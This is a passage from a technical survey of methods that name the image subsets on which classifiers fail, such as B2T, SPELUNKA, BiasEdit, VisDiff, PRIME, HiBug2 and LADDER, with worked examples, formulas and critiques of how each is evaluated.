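The comparison is somewhat unfair to B2T because it covers only classes where Clarify had succeeded, and Lee and colleagues seem to have measured accuracy on the same validation images they had studied when writing the phrases. They had also used a B2T-like procedure to choose which classes to examine, and the interface showed them ten keywords from captions as a starting point. Some of B2T's names also look reasonable. For rifles it gave "soldier", and the classifier got all eight of those images wrong, while Clarify's phrase was "wooden barrel". Both names could be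 right. A more basic limit is that a short keyword cannot express a description like "person holding a magnifying glass", which is one reason later methods produce longer descriptions.

Another weakness is that a caption describes the whole picture, including parts that had no effect on the classifier. *ViG-Bias* (2024) first computes a heatmap of the regions that mattered most for the prediction, then restricts the description to those regions. If a classifier responds to a man's hair, this can keep his tie out of the caption and the keyword list. But the heatmap only gives a location. Hair length, hair colour and lighting all affect the same pixels, so an engineer would still have to find out which of them matters.

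### Counting words instead of scoring them

Another method drops the CLIP score and compares how often each word occurs in two sets of captions. *SPELUNKA* (Parent, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) does this for models that rank images by how well they fit a query. Because this task has no labels and therefore no errors, *SPELUNKA* compares the captions of the highest-ranked images with those of the full collection.

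BLIP, another captioner, describes every image, and a language model extracts objects and descriptors of at most two words from the captions. The software merges near-synonyms such as "tv" and "television" and drops anything that occurs fewer than ten times. For each remaining attribute, it takes the share of captions that mention the attribute among the top-ranked images and subtracts the share among all images. It repeats the calculation on 1,000 random resamples of the data and keeps the differences whose 95% interval excludes zero.

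When the AIMv2 model ranked images from FairFace, a collection of face photographs, for the query "person", the share of images described as "Asian woman" was 18.7 percentage points higher in the top results than in the whole collection. Parent and colleagues repeated the query on a second collection of faces. Of 15 differences found with several ranking models, 14 had the same sign there, although some nearly vanished. The difference for "shirt" with one CLIP model fell from 6.1 points to 0.4.

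They also planted a bias by turning a random half of the Dollar Street television pictures grey, then used a CLIP model to retrieve "expensive" ones. None of the top 20 was grey, which would happen about once in a million times if colour made no difference. SPELUNKA ranked "black-and-white" as the strongest association.

The headline result, an average AUROC of 0.93, came from a third test. Parent and colleagues measured each image's similarity to the 16 attributes with the largest differences, then trained a classifier on these similarities to predict whether the image would be in the top 5%. An adaptation of Domino scored between 0.72 and 0.86 on the same six queries. But the similarities came from the same model that had ranked the images, so the result shows that the attributes together reproduce the model's ranking well but doesn't establish whether the images really have those attributes.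 B2T's correlation of −0.95 has the same weakness.

For a classifier, the same counting rule can compare the captions of misclassified and correctly classified images. The names then depend entirely on the captioner and no longer on CLIP's similarities.

### When the captioner also struggles with the hard images

Captioners overlook some things and invent others. Parent and colleagues argue that this doesn't matter for the direction of a difference. Let *p* be the true share of images in a set that have an attribute. Let α be the chance that the caption mentions the attribute when it is there, and β the chance that the caption mentions it when it isn't. The expected share of captions that mention it is

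$$q=\alpha p+\beta(1-p)=\beta+(\alpha-\beta)\,p$$

For two sets *A* and *B*, subtracting one share from the other cancels the first β:

$$q_A-q_B=(\alpha-\beta)(p_A-p_B)$$

As long as α is larger than β, the observed difference has the same sign as the true one but is smaller. With α = 0.6 and β = 0.05, a true difference of 20 points appears as 11.

This holds for expected shares, and chance can still flip the sign in a small sample. Parent and colleagues prove that, with probability 1 − δ, the observed difference lies within

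$$\epsilon=\sqrt{\tfrac12\left(\tfrac1k+\tfrac1n\right)\log\tfrac4\delta}$$

of its expected value for *k* top-ranked images out of *n*. For 100 images out of 2,000 and 95% confidence, that is about 15 points. Most of the differences they report on FairFace are smaller, so for those the evidence is the resampling and the second dataset, and the theorem doesn't help.

The larger problem is that the derivation uses the same α and β for both sets. That is doubtful when one set consists of a classifier's mistakes. Dark, blurred or cluttered pictures are hard for a classifier and probably for a captioner as well. Suppose 30% of the images have the attribute in both sets and the false-positive rate is 0.05 in both, but the captioner detects the attribute in 90% of the correct images that have it and in only 60% of the misclassified ones. The observed shares are

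$$q_{\text{correct}}=0.05+0.85\times0.30=0.305$$

$$q_{\text{wrong}}=0.05+0.55\times0.30=0.215$$

The captions show a difference of 9 points where none exists. The attribute looks as if it protects against errors.

With the same rates, a real failure can also be missed. About 46% of the misclassified images would need to have the attribute for their observed share to reach 0.305. An attribute present in 40% of the errors and 30% of the correct images would therefore still seem rarer among the errors.

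False positives cause the opposite problem. If a captioner describes dark rooms as caves and the classifier also fails on dark rooms, "cave" will be more common in the captions of misclassified images even if the dataset contains no caves. This probably happened with the wardrobes.

Some of the evidence is reassuring. In SPELUNKA's tests on jewellery, the frequencies from the captions tracked those from the dataset's own labels, and three captioners gave similar results. But the test images were clean product photographs that were not selected for difficulty.

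Zhang, Fryer and colleagues (2024), in *Common Sense Bias Modeling for Classification Tasks*, compared captions with labels on MS-COCO, a dataset of everyday scenes. The correlation between what the captions mentioned and what the labels recorded was 0.545 for 20 randomly chosen attributes. It was 0.781 when they compared the associations between pairs of attributes. They conclude that trends across a dataset hold despite errors in individual captions, although the 95% intervals are wide and overlap. Like the jewellery test, this test doesn't separate the images a classifier gets wrong from those it gets right.

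An engineer can check the assumption directly by looking at, say, 100 correct and 100 misclassified images and recording how often the captions miss or invent the attribute in each set. Solving the equation above for the true share gives

$$p=\frac{q-\beta}{\alpha-\beta}$$

Using the right rates for each set returns both observed shares in the example to 0.30. A rare attribute needs more than 100 images because α depends only on the images that have that attribute.

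### When there are too few errors

All comparisons between misclassified and correctly classified images need enough misclassified ones, and a badly biased dataset may have too few. If every young face is a woman's and every old face a man's, a classifier can use sex in place of age and still get nearly every held-out image right. FACTS eases a similar problem by training a more biased classifier, but it needs at least some bias-conflicting images, such as young men or old women in this example.

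Seo, Park and colleagues (2026), in *BiasEdit*, leave the classifier out and count attributes over the whole training set. LLaVA lists the attributes of every image. For each class, the software keeps those that make the class more likely, so that P(class | attribute) is larger than P(class). This test alone lets through accidents, such as an attribute that occurs in a single image. Among the attributes that pass, the software therefore picks the one with the highest mutual information with the class:

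$$I(Z;W)=H(Z)-H(Z\mid W)$$

*Z* records whether an image belongs to the class, *W* records whether it has the attribute, and *H* is entropy, a measure of uncertainty. The formula measures how much knowing the attribute reduces uncertainty about the class.

In a set of 500 waterbirds and 500 landbirds, if "water" applies to 450 of the waterbirds and 50 of the landbirds, its mutual information with the class is 0.53 bits out of a possible 1. If "snow" applies to one waterbird and nothing else, it predicts the class perfectly when it occurs, but its mutual information is only 0.001 bits.

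Seo and colleagues show that both conditions are necessary. On BFFHQ, a set of faces in which young people are mostly women and old people mostly men, the first condition alone yielded "snacks" for the young and "brazil" for the old. Mutual information alone yielded "man" for both. With two classes, an attribute carries as much information about one class as about the other, so mutual information can't indicate which class the attribute belongs to. Together, the conditions yielded "woman" for the young and "man" for the old.

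They compared this with B2T while varying the share of bias-conflicting images in the training data. These are the top keywords for BFFHQ.

| Bias-conflicting images | B2T, young / old | BiasEdit, young / old |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | glasses / jugglings | woman / man |
| 1% | man / hat | woman / man |
| 5% | man / woman | woman / man |

At 5%, both methods produce correct names. B2T names the people the classifier gets wrong, young men and old women, while BiasEdit names the cue that comes with each label. At 0%, B2T has little material to mine, and the names it produces are useless.

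BiasEdit is stable because it doesn't use a classifier, so the names it produces are not evidence about any classifier's errors. Nam and colleagues' colour experiment showed that a correlation in the data can do little harm. Mutual information also can't distinguish a spurious attribute from one that is part of the label's meaning. On coloured digits, BiasEdit correctly ranked "red" first for the digit 0, but it ranked "circle" third in two of the three settings, and roundness is a large part of what defines a 0. The software removes only the class name from the candidates.

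Zhang and colleagues give that decision to a person. Their software extracts noun phrases from the captions, groups phrases with similar meanings, and measures how strongly each pair of groups occurs together with the phi coefficient:

$$\phi=\frac{n_{11}n_{00}-n_{10}n_{01}}{\sqrt{n_{1\cdot}\,n_{0\cdot}\,n_{\cdot1}\,n_{\cdot0}}}$$

Here *n*₁₁ is the number of images with both attributes, *n*₀₀ the number with neither, and *n*₁₀ and *n*₀₁ the numbers with only one. The terms in the denominator are the numbers of images with and without each attribute. A positive value means the two attributes occur together more often than expected by chance. A reviewer then discards harmless pairs such as "teeth" and "smile" and keeps suspicious ones such as "cat" and "couch".

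If the grouping threshold is loose, the software merges "man" and "woman" into "people", and the reviewer no longer sees the link between men and glasses in CelebA.

Zhang and colleagues then trained ordinary classifiers for some of the suspicious pairs. A television classifier averaged 89.3% accuracy over the four combinations of television and chair, but only 72.6% on pictures with a chair and no television. For cats and keyboards, the average was 97.2% and the worst combination was 94.8%. Both pairs had passed the count and the human review, but only the first showed a large drop in accuracy.

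## Describing the difference between two sets of images or texts

The keyword methods compare a classifier's mistakes with its correct predictions, but any two collections can be compared in the same way. *Describing Differences in Image Sets with Natural Language* (Dunlap, Zhang and colleagues, 2023) calls the general task "set difference captioning". Given sets *A* and *B*, the task is to find a sentence that is true of more images in *A* than in *B*. To name an error slice, an engineer puts the images the classifier got wrong in *A* and those it got right in *B*.

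Most systems for this task use two models. A proposer looks at a few examples from each set and suggests descriptions, and a ranker scores each suggestion on many more examples. Researchers first developed this approach for text.

### Differences between texts

Zhong, Snell and colleagues (2022), in *Describing Differences between Text Distributions with Natural Language*, used the language model GPT-3 to propose descriptions. GPT-3 could read only about 2,000 tokens (words or pieces of words) at a time, so each prompt held five texts from each set. Five texts can easily be unrepresentative, so the researchers trained a classifier to tell the two sets apart and, for some prompts, chose from the texts it classified most confidently. For each of the 60 descriptions they collected, a question-answering model judged which text fitted the description better in 400 random pairs, each with one text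 from each set.

The method was tested on 54 classification tasks that already had human-written descriptions. With a small version of GPT-3 as the proposer and no ranker, one of the top five descriptions was close to the human one in 7% of the tasks. Adding the ranker raised this to 31%, training the proposer on examples raised it to 61%, and using a larger proposer raised it to 76%.

Zhong and colleagues ran a causal test of one of their findings. Using their system, they had found that spam in a collection of text messages contained more hyperlinks. They then ran ten of their own messages with links through a classifier trained on that collection. It labelled all ten as spam, but when they removed the links, it labelled none as spam. The sample was small, but the messages were otherwise unchanged.

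A description can also be true but useless. If *A* holds essays with high marks and *B* essays with low marks, "achieves higher scores" separates them perfectly but doesn't help a teacher who wants to know how the writing styles differ. In *Goal Driven Discovery of Distributional Differences via Language Descriptions*, Zhong, Zhang and colleagues (2023) therefore tell the proposer what the user wants to know. They judge each description on its relevance to that goal and its validity, which is roughly the share of texts in *A* that fit the description minus the share in *B*.

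To test this, they generated 300 pairs of text collections, each with two differences. In one pair, all of *A* is in English and all of *B* is in French. Between 60% and 100% of *A* is also about sports, and the same share of *B* is about art. If the goal is to compare topics, the answer "is in English" counts as wrong, even though language is the larger difference. The table shows how often each version of the system gave the right answer.

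| Proposer | Goal and ranker | Ranker only | Goal only | Neither |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3 (text-davinci-003) | 12% | 2% | 4% | 1% |
| GPT-4 | 27% | 15% | 8% | 5% |

Even the best version missed the relevant difference in almost three-quarters of the cases. Misclassified images can also differ from correctly classified ones in several ways, so an engineer faces the same problem.

### How VisDiff works

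Dunlap and colleagues adapted the method to images and called it VisDiff. The captioning model BLIP-2 describes 20 random images from each set. GPT-4 reads the 40 captions and lists ten concepts that seem more common in *A*. Three rounds with new samples produce 30 candidates. CLIP then measures how similar each candidate is to every image in both sets. VisDiff uses a t-test to remove candidates whose similarities don't differ significantly between the sets, and ranks the rest. B2T's keywords have to occur in the captions, but GPT-4 can generalise, for example from captions about jockeys to "horse racing events".

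The proposer can work from a sample because it only has to come up with the right description once, and the ranker can discard bad suggestions. But 20 images per set are too few to compare the suggestions reliably. Suppose an attribute occurs in 30% of *A* and 20% of *B*. In random samples of 20 images from each set, the attribute will be no more common in the sample from *A* than in the one from *B* almost 30% of the time. With 1,000 images from each set, the standard error of the difference falls from about 14 percentage points to 2.

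Ranking with CLIP also takes little compute. CLIP embeds each image and each description once, so 30 descriptions and 10,000 images take 10,030 embeddings. Asking a model whether each description fits each image would take 300,000 queries.

VisDiff ranks the descriptions by AUROC, as Kim and colleagues did with keywords, but it measures the share of pairs in which the image from *A* fits the description better, so a high value now means that the description fits the errors. Suppose three misclassified faces have similarities of 0.28, 0.25 and 0.21 to "man", and three correctly classified faces have 0.24, 0.20 and 0.18. The first two misclassified faces each score higher than all three correct ones, and the third scores higher than two of them. The misclassified face therefore scores higher in eight of the nine pairs, which gives an AUROC of 8/9, or 0.89.

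If CLIP could detect an attribute perfectly, and ties counted as half, the formula would be

$$\text{AUROC}=\tfrac12+\tfrac12(a-b)$$

where *a* is the share of *A* that has the attribute and *b* is the share of *B*. An attribute found in 1% of *A* and nowhere in *B* would score only 0.505.

### Testing VisDiff on known differences

VisDiffBench contains 187 pairs of image sets with a known difference. For 150 of them, GPT-4 wrote pairs of phrases at three levels of difficulty, and Dunlap and colleagues took the top 100 image search results for each phrase. One easy pair compares dogs playing in a park with cats playing in a park, a medium one compares SUVs with sedans, and a hard one compares men wearing Rolex watches with men wearing Omegas. The other 37 pairs compare ordinary ImageNet pictures with versions in another style or setting, such as sketches or scenes at dusk.

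GPT-4 also judges the answers, giving full, half or no marks. On 200 answers, its marks correlated at 0.80 with the average marks of four people. It is sometimes too strict, and gave "green apples" only half a mark because the expected answer was "green apples in a basket". *VDiff-Bench* (2026), a test on pairs of single images, needs no judge because the model chooses from a list of answers that people have checked, but this is easier than coming up with a description.

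The table shows the average mark for the top-ranked answer with different proposers and rankers.

| Proposer | Ranker | Easy | Medium | Hard | Style and setting |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Difference between average BLIP-2 vectors | CLIP | 48% | 13% | 12% | 68% |
| LLaVA, shown the images | CLIP | 71% | 39% | 28% | 27% |
| GPT-4V, shown the images | CLIP | 95% | 75% | 57% | 86% |
| GPT-4, given captions | Language model reading captions | 60% | 49% | 31% | 42% |
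| GPT-4, given captions | LLaVA answering questions about images | 78% | 58% | 38% | 78% |
| GPT-4, given captions (VisDiff) | CLIP | 88% | 75% | 61% | 78% |

Proposing from captions was consistently better than using LLaVA, by a large margin. Dunlap and colleagues make this claim more generally, but GPT-4V did as well or better in three of the four columns and fell short on the hard pairs by the equivalent of two pairs out of 50. The choice of ranker made a clearer difference. The two alternatives to CLIP output only yes or no, while CLIP's similarities also show how well a description fits. Without any ranker, VisDiff's score on the hard pairs fell from 61% to 54%.

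VisDiff's top answer scored about 75% on average over all 187 pairs. People who compared the same sets wrote down the expected difference 76% of the time, so VisDiff's performance is close to theirs, although the two figures come from different scoring methods.

These sets are much cleaner than a classifier's errors, so Dunlap and colleagues swapped images between the two sets in the hard pairs. When 70% of *A* and 30% of *B* fitted the description, the score fell from 63% to 49%. In the earlier example, 55% of the misclassified blond faces and 5% of the correctly classified ones show men. That difference is slightly larger, so VisDiff should have a fair chance of finding "man", but many attributes are less common among the errors than men are in this example.

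### What VisDiff found in real classifiers

Dunlap and colleagues then put the ImageNet pictures that two ResNet classifiers both got wrong in *A* and the correctly classified ones in *B*. The top descriptions were "humanized object items" and "people interacting with objects". To check this, they used a separate object detector to find people, and compared accuracy on images with and without people in classes that had roughly equal numbers of each. One classifier got 67.2% right with people and 70.0% without, and the other got 68.8% and 72.3%. The effect seems to be real, but if half the images show people, the error rate on those images is less than 2 points above the overall rate, while Johnson and colleagues require a gap of 20 points.

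VisDiff can also compare two classifiers. In the classes where CLIP most outperformed a ResNet, the images that only CLIP got right more often showed "brands and specific product labeling". CLIP recognised 96% of tobacco shops and the ResNet 50%. The top description for that class was "sign hanging from the side of a building". This fits earlier findings that CLIP responds to written words, even misleading ones, such as an "iPod" label stuck on an apple.

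VisDiff also compared ImageNet with ImageNetV2, a newer test set on which classifiers are 11 to 14 points less accurate, although its creators tried to copy the original procedure. The top description of ImageNetV2 was "photos taken from Instagram". This is plausible because the newer images were uploaded from 2012 to 2014, when Instagram was growing quickly. However, nobody tested whether Instagram-style photographs cause the drop in accuracy.

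Dunlap and colleagues used a stronger check when they compared two versions of the image generator Stable Diffusion. VisDiff proposed descriptions from images made with one set of prompts, and they then scored those descriptions on images made with a second set. "Vibrant colors" scored 0.72 on the first set and 0.70 on the second, so that difference wasn't specific to the original prompts.

### What stronger models changed

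In *Understanding Autonomous Driving Datasets by Describing Differences between Image Subsets*, Truetsch, Hauser and colleagues (2026) built a benchmark of traffic images, each centred on one object, such as a car or a pedestrian. Their proposer was Qwen3-VL, a vision-language model that can read many images at once, so it no longer needed captions. Their ranker was SigLIP 2, a newer model of the same kind as CLIP. They also tried giving Qwen3-VL 100 images from each set and having it rank its own suggestions. These are the average marks for the top answer.

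| Method | Web images | Driving images sorted by annotations | Driving images sorted with CLIP |
|---|---|---|---|
| Proposer sees images, separate ranker | 73% | 56% | 64% |
| Proposer reads captions, separate ranker | 70% | 60% | 63% |
| One model proposes and ranks | 64% | 53% | 49% |

The newer models simplified the method, but there is little evidence that they made it more accurate. The first method in the table scored 84%, 75% and 59% on easy, medium and hard web images, similar to VisDiff's 88%, 75% and 61%. This comparison is rough because the benchmarks differ.

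A separate ranker also protects against false alarms. When Truetsch and colleagues shuffled the two sets completely, so that no real difference remained, the single model still named the original difference in 35% of cases. It had probably detected two kinds of image in the mixture and assigned one to each set.

*ImageSet2Text* (2025) builds a graph describing each whole set and gives the proposer the two graphs instead of captions of single images. Its descriptions were better than VisDiff's in five of six comparisons on the 150 pairs from the image search.

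### When the proposer never sees the difference

A ranker can only score descriptions that have already been proposed. If an attribute occurs in 1% of *A*, a sample of 20 images has an 18% chance of containing it, and three samples have a 45% chance. Larger samples don't necessarily help, since VisDiff's results got worse when GPT-4 was given more than 20 captions per set, possibly because language models tend to miss details in long prompts.

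Truetsch and colleagues measured the effect by adding unrelated images to both sets. Accuracy held up until about half the images were unrelated, then fell quickly. None of the methods worked reliably on very rare differences, which can matter a lot in driving. In nuImages, a collection of driving photographs, only 42 of 784,444 labelled vehicles are ambulances. Three random samples of 20 vehicles together have about a 0.3% chance of including an ambulance.

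A classifier's errors usually have several causes, so each cause may account for only a small part of *A*. Clustering the errors first, as Domino does, and then describing each cluster would make images that share a cause more common in the sample.

Captions can omit even a common difference. VisDiff failed to distinguish cupcakes topped with buttercream from those topped with fondant because the captions were too general. Giving the proposer images instead of captions avoids this problem if the proposer can detect the difference.

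### When the ranker can't recognise the right answer

CLIP is poor at judging positions, so VisDiff tends to give a low rank to descriptions such as "a plant to the left of the couch". Small changes in wording can also change the ranking. When VisDiff compared images of birds and aeroplanes in the sky, "images of seagulls in flight" ranked above "birds in flight". Dunlap and colleagues attribute this to a few extreme similarities, but AUROC depends only on the order of the similarities. In the example with six faces, raising the similarity of 0.28 to 0.90 would leave the AUROC at 8/9. It seems more likely that CLIP's similarity scores for the seagull description happen to separate birds of all kinds from aeroplanes more cleanly.

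The problem is much worse for specialised images. *RadDiff* (Shen, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) tested VisDiff on 57 pairs of chest X-ray sets, such as patients with and without a tube in the chest, then replaced VisDiff's parts one at a time with models trained on X-rays. The second column below shows each method's score when the judge counted the best answer anywhere in the list.

| Method | Top answer | Best answer in the list |
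|---|---|---|
| VisDiff | 2% | 29% |
| With captions from an X-ray model | 10% | 78% |
| With an X-ray ranker as well | 29% | 78% |
| Complete RadDiff system | 47% | 90% |

With better captions, the right description was usually among the candidates, but CLIP rarely ranked it first. Changing the ranker nearly tripled the score for the top answer without adding new candidates. The complete system also shows the proposer the images, feeds the best candidates back for further rounds and zooms in on relevant regions. It still scored only 23% on the hardest pairs.

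### When the largest difference is the wrong one

A more basic weakness of AUROC for error slices is that it favours common attributes over severe failures. In the earlier example, the classifier got 100 of the 1,000 blond faces wrong. The numbers for "man" come from that example, and the other two attributes are invented. The AUROC column assumes that the ranker detects every attribute perfectly.

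| Attribute | Among 100 errors | Among 900 correct images | AUROC | Error gap in points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Man | 55 | 45 | 0.75 | 45 |
| Indoors | 80 | 540 | 0.60 | 3 |
| Blue stage light | 10 | 0 | 0.55 | 90 |

"Indoors" ranks above "blue stage light", although the classifier does almost as well indoors as on the whole class and gets every face in blue light wrong. This may also be why VisDiff's top descriptions for the ResNet errors had such a small effect. An engineer who wants the worst failures should use the ranker to find images that fit each description and then compare the classifier's accuracy across descriptions.

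Mixing classes creates another misleading difference. If a classifier is less accurate on appliances than on animals, appliances will be overrepresented among its errors, and a description that mentions appliances will rank highly without explaining why the classifier fails on a particular one. VisDiff's list for the ResNet errors included "electronics and appliances", which may be an example. Comparing images within one class removes this effect, but a description can still name something that only occurs alongside the real cause.

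A difference between two sets of images can easily turn into a claim about a model, as it does in Shen and colleagues' audit of a race classifier. They trained the classifier to predict patients' race from chest X-rays, then compared the images it confidently labelled White with those it confidently labelled Asian. The descriptions for the White group mentioned tubes and other devices, while seven of the top ten for the Asian group mentioned normal findings. Shen and colleagues conclude that the classifier relies on such cues and underdiagnoses Asian patients. But they didn't test whether removing a tube changes its prediction, and the classifier predicts race, not disease, so it can't underdiagnose anyone. The normal findings may only mean that the Asian patients in the sample were healthier.

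## Starting from attributes that a language model proposes

Most of the methods described so far start with a classifier's errors and then look for words that describe them. An engineer can also start by listing attributes that might cause errors, then find the images that have each attribute and measure the classifier's accuracy on them. DrML does this with sentences in place of images, and several newer methods have a language model write the list.

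Every slice has a name from the start, and the measurement gives its error gap directly. In the earlier example of blond faces with hats, a clustering method could report "wearing a hat" as a failure, but a method that starts with the attribute also counts the faces with hats that the classifier got right and finds a gap of zero.

Clusters in an embedding space also match attributes poorly. *PRIME* (Rezaei, Saberi and colleagues, 2023) compared the distance between the CLIP vectors of two CelebA portraits that share at least five labelled attributes with the distance between those of two random portraits. The pair with shared attributes was farther apart 34% of the time, compared with the 50% expected if shared attributes made no difference to the distance.

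This method tests only the attributes on the list. If a classifier fails on every face in blue stage light and the language model never suggests lighting, the method will miss the failure. A longer list helps, but with enough attributes, some will show high error rates by chance.

### A person steering the search

Gao, Ilharco and colleagues (2022), in *Adaptive Testing of Computer Vision Models*, let a person control the list of attributes. The user of their tool, AdaVision, types a topic such as "stop sign", and CLIP retrieves matching pictures from LAION-5B, a collection of 5 billion captioned web images. The tool runs the vision model being tested on these pictures, and the user marks some of them as passes, failures or off-topic.

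For the next round, AdaVision blends the vectors of up to three on-topic pictures, preferably failures, into one vector *q_i*. It then combines this with the vector *q_t* of the topic's name:

$$q=\frac{\sin(\lambda\alpha)\,q_t+\sin((1-\lambda)\alpha)\,q_i}{\sin\alpha}$$

Here α is the angle between the two vectors and λ is a random number between 0 and 1. When λ is near 1, the search stays close to the phrase, and when it is near 0, the search returns pictures that resemble the known failures. A small classifier trained on the user's marks ranks likely failures first.

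GPT-3 suggests further topics. One prompt is a request for conditions that would make a stop sign hard to see, and a later prompt includes topics that have already produced many failures. Bad suggestions do little harm because the user can ignore them.

In a study, 40 people with graduate-level training tested strong vision models for 15 to 20 minutes with the full tool and again with a plain CLIP search. They found almost twice as many failures with the full tool. Twelve of them found at least two failure-prone topics with the full tool, but only one did with the plain search. The plain version lacked the topic suggestions, the adaptive retrieval and the automatic marks, so the study doesn't show how much GPT-3 alone contributed. In a separate test with 12 fixed topics, adaptive retrieval helped without suggestions from GPT-3.

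Searching near known failures inflates the share of failures among the results, so that share can't be used as the topic's failure rate. Gao and colleagues therefore retrieved new images using only the topic's name and labelled the first 50 that fitted the topic. They compared 30 AdaVision topics with 30 names from each of two versions of Domino, covering six kinds of object such as bananas and brooms. The table gives the average failure rates.

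| Source of the names | ViT-H/14 | ResNet-50 |
|---|---|---|
| Generic phrase ("a photo of" the object) | 1.3% | 15.7% |
| Domino, names from filled-in templates | 8.6% | 20.4% |
| Domino, names from a captioner | 7.3% | 25.5% |
| AdaVision | 28.5% | 56.9% |

The AdaVision topics came from testing ViT-H/14, the stronger classifier, but ResNet-50 failed on them more often. The averages for Domino exclude names that made no sense or described a different object. These were 62% of the names from templates and 33% of those from the captioner. Some of the remaining names described a group well but did not describe a failure. For example, ViT-H/14 failed on only 10% of new images of a woman on a chair holding a broom.

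Several AdaVision topics pointed to a misleading cue. For example, ViT-H/14 associated kitchen counters with microwaves and labeled pictures of bananas on a counter as microwaves. Fine-tuning it on 600 images from the 30 topics raised its accuracy on new images of those topics from 72.6% to 91.2%. But fine-tuning on 600 generic pictures of the same objects raised it to 82.5%, so more than half of the gain didn't depend on using images from those topics.

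### Tagging every image and searching the combinations

PRIME replaces the person with an exhaustive search. It doesn't use a language model to write the list. Instead, the Recognize Anything Model (RAM), which is trained to recognise common objects and properties, tags every image. The software drops rare tags, which leaves about 100 per class, and checks every combination of up to four. A combination *S* counts as a failure if enough images have all its tags, if accuracy on those images is far enough below the accuracy for the class, and if every tag *t* in it is necessary:

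$$\text{accuracy}(S\setminus t)\;\ge\;\text{accuracy}(S)+b$$

The left-hand side is the accuracy on images that have every other tag in *S*, whether or not they have *t*. The margin *b* is 10 points for pairs, 5 for triples and 2.5 for four tags. This condition keeps irrelevant words out of the names. If a classifier fails on apes in trees, "ape, tree, green" is not listed unless accuracy is even lower when the picture also contains something green.

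For a classifier of 17 kinds of animal, the search took less than five minutes and returned 132 failures, only 36 of which had a single tag. One of those with several tags was black apes hanging from branches. On images that the search hadn't used, accuracy was between 69% and 73% for apes with any one of the tags "black", "hang" and "branch", about 55% with any two, and 41% with all three. A method that returns single keywords would have missed the lower accuracy on combinations of tags.

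Most of the failures also appeared on images that the search hadn't used. The search required a drop of 30 points, and about 86% of the animal failures showed a drop of at least 25 points on the new images.

Lists of tags can be hard to interpret, though. Accuracy on foxes fell from 82% to 35% when the tags included "zoo" and "white", but "white" could describe the fox or another object in the picture. For cats, the tags for failures included "bengal tiger", "zoo" and "enclosure". Some pictures labelled as cats may show tigers, in which case the engineer should correct the labels.

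The results also depend on the tagger. Rezaei and colleagues checked RAM by hand on 100 pictures of butterflies and found an average precision of 87% and recall of 82%. But the classifier got nearly every butterfly right, so this check doesn't show how well RAM tags the images that the classifier gets wrong. If the tagger and the classifier both make more mistakes on dark or cluttered pictures, the tags can distort the error rates in the same way as bad captions.

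*HiBug* adds a language model to this design. ChatGPT suggests task-relevant attributes, and vision-language models find them in the images. Chen, Zhao and Xu (2025) point out in *HiBug2* that these attributes mostly describe the main object and neglect the background, and that the tags can be inconsistent. For example, "wheel" may record a shape for one vehicle and a colour for another.

In HiBug2, GPT lists attributes of the main object, the background and the whole image. It also compares pairs of images from the dataset to find differences between them, and suggests features that could make two similar classes hard to tell apart. GPT then lists possible values for each attribute, looks at some of the images to fill gaps in the list, and assigns every image one value per attribute.

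### The cost of combinations

The number of combinations grows quickly. With 50 tags that are each present or absent, the number of pairs and triples in which all the tags are present is

$$\binom{50}{2}=1{,}225\qquad\text{and}\qquad\binom{50}{3}=19{,}600$$

Attributes with several possible values make the search much larger. With *n* attributes that have at most *m* values each, the number of combinations of up to *k* attributes is at most

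$$\sum_{i=1}^{k}\binom{n}{i}m^i$$

For 50 attributes with four values each, the triples alone number 19,600 × 4³, or about 1.25 million.

HiBug2 shortens the search by ignoring groups of fewer than ten images. Adding a condition can never increase the number of images in a group, so if only nine bears are both white and indoors, the software can skip every longer combination that contains those two values. It can't skip combinations based on accuracy, because an extra condition may raise or lower accuracy. The search was about 115 times faster than checking every combination for three attributes, and about 510 times faster for four.

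A faster search can still produce chance findings. On pictures of five kinds of bear, HiBug2 returned 1,086 error slices with three attributes for a ResNet classifier, 499 for CLIP and 384 for BLIP. The model's accuracy on each slice was at least 20 points below its overall accuracy.

Suppose a classifier has an overall accuracy of 80% and its errors are unrelated to any attribute. On a random group of ten images, it has a 12% chance of scoring 60% or lower. If each of the 19,600 triples in the first example contained ten images, about 2,400 would count as error slices. With 100 images in each, the expected number would be less than one.

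HiBug2 removes combinations on which the model does better than on the larger groups that contain them. This wouldn't help much here, because the model will usually do worse on a small group whose accuracy is low by chance than on the larger groups. Raising the minimum size removes many more false alarms but also removes rare failures. Chen and colleagues also measure the drop from the model's overall accuracy, not from its accuracy on the class, so one difficult kind of bear could produce a long list of slices even if none of the named attributes mattered.

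### Hypotheses from captions of easy images

A list of tags can record that a picture contains a yellow box and a red box but not which is on the left. Ghosh, Syed and colleagues (2024), in *LADDER*, give the language model whole sentences, which can describe such relations. They choose the sentences using the classifier's own internal representation, Φ(*x*). A learned function π converts this into a vector in CLIP's space, and for each class the software computes

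$$\Delta=\text{mean of }\pi(\Phi(x))\text{ over correct images}-\text{mean of }\pi(\Phi(x))\text{ over misclassified images}$$

It then retrieves the captions whose vectors fit Δ best, 200 for ordinary photographs and 100 for medical images. For waterbirds, these include captions of gulls and ducks on the ocean. GPT-4o reads the captions without seeing the images and proposes attributes that the classifier may rely on, along with several sentences for testing each one. The software scores every image by how similar π(Φ(*x*)) is to the average of those sentences. The images with low scores become an error slice if their error rate is at least 10% above the class's error rate.

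Domino and B2T usually name what the misclassified images have in common, such as "man", whereas LADDER names the cue they lack, as in "waterbirds without water". This makes the misleading cue easier to identify. In a test with coloured boxes, where one class always had the yellow box to the left of the red one, GPT-4o was able to identify the classifier's dependence on position only because the captions mentioned it.

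The measured error rates are less convincing than the hypotheses. On X-rays of collapsed lungs, a classifier was about 98% accurate on patients that LADDER scored as having a chest tube and 31% accurate on the rest. But the score comes from the classifier's own representation. If the classifier mistakes a patient for a healthy one, the X-ray may end up far from any sentence about treating a collapsed lung, even if a tube is visible. The low-scoring group would then contain many errors because of how LADDER selected it.

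Elsewhere in the same paper, a standard classifier is 60.3% accurate on patients without tubes. The two figures may come from different sets of images, but one would expect a difference this large if the score partly reflects the classifier's prediction. An engineer could avoid the problem by using labels, or a separate model, to decide which patients have a tube.

Another LADDER experiment uses independent labels. GPT-4o proposed hypotheses from the records that accompany mammograms, and Ghosh and colleagues measured accuracy using the recorded values. The classifier's accuracy differed by 19.5 points between patients aged 70 or over and younger patients. This is good evidence that error rates differ between the two groups, though the groups may also differ in many ways other than age.

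### Starting without labelled images

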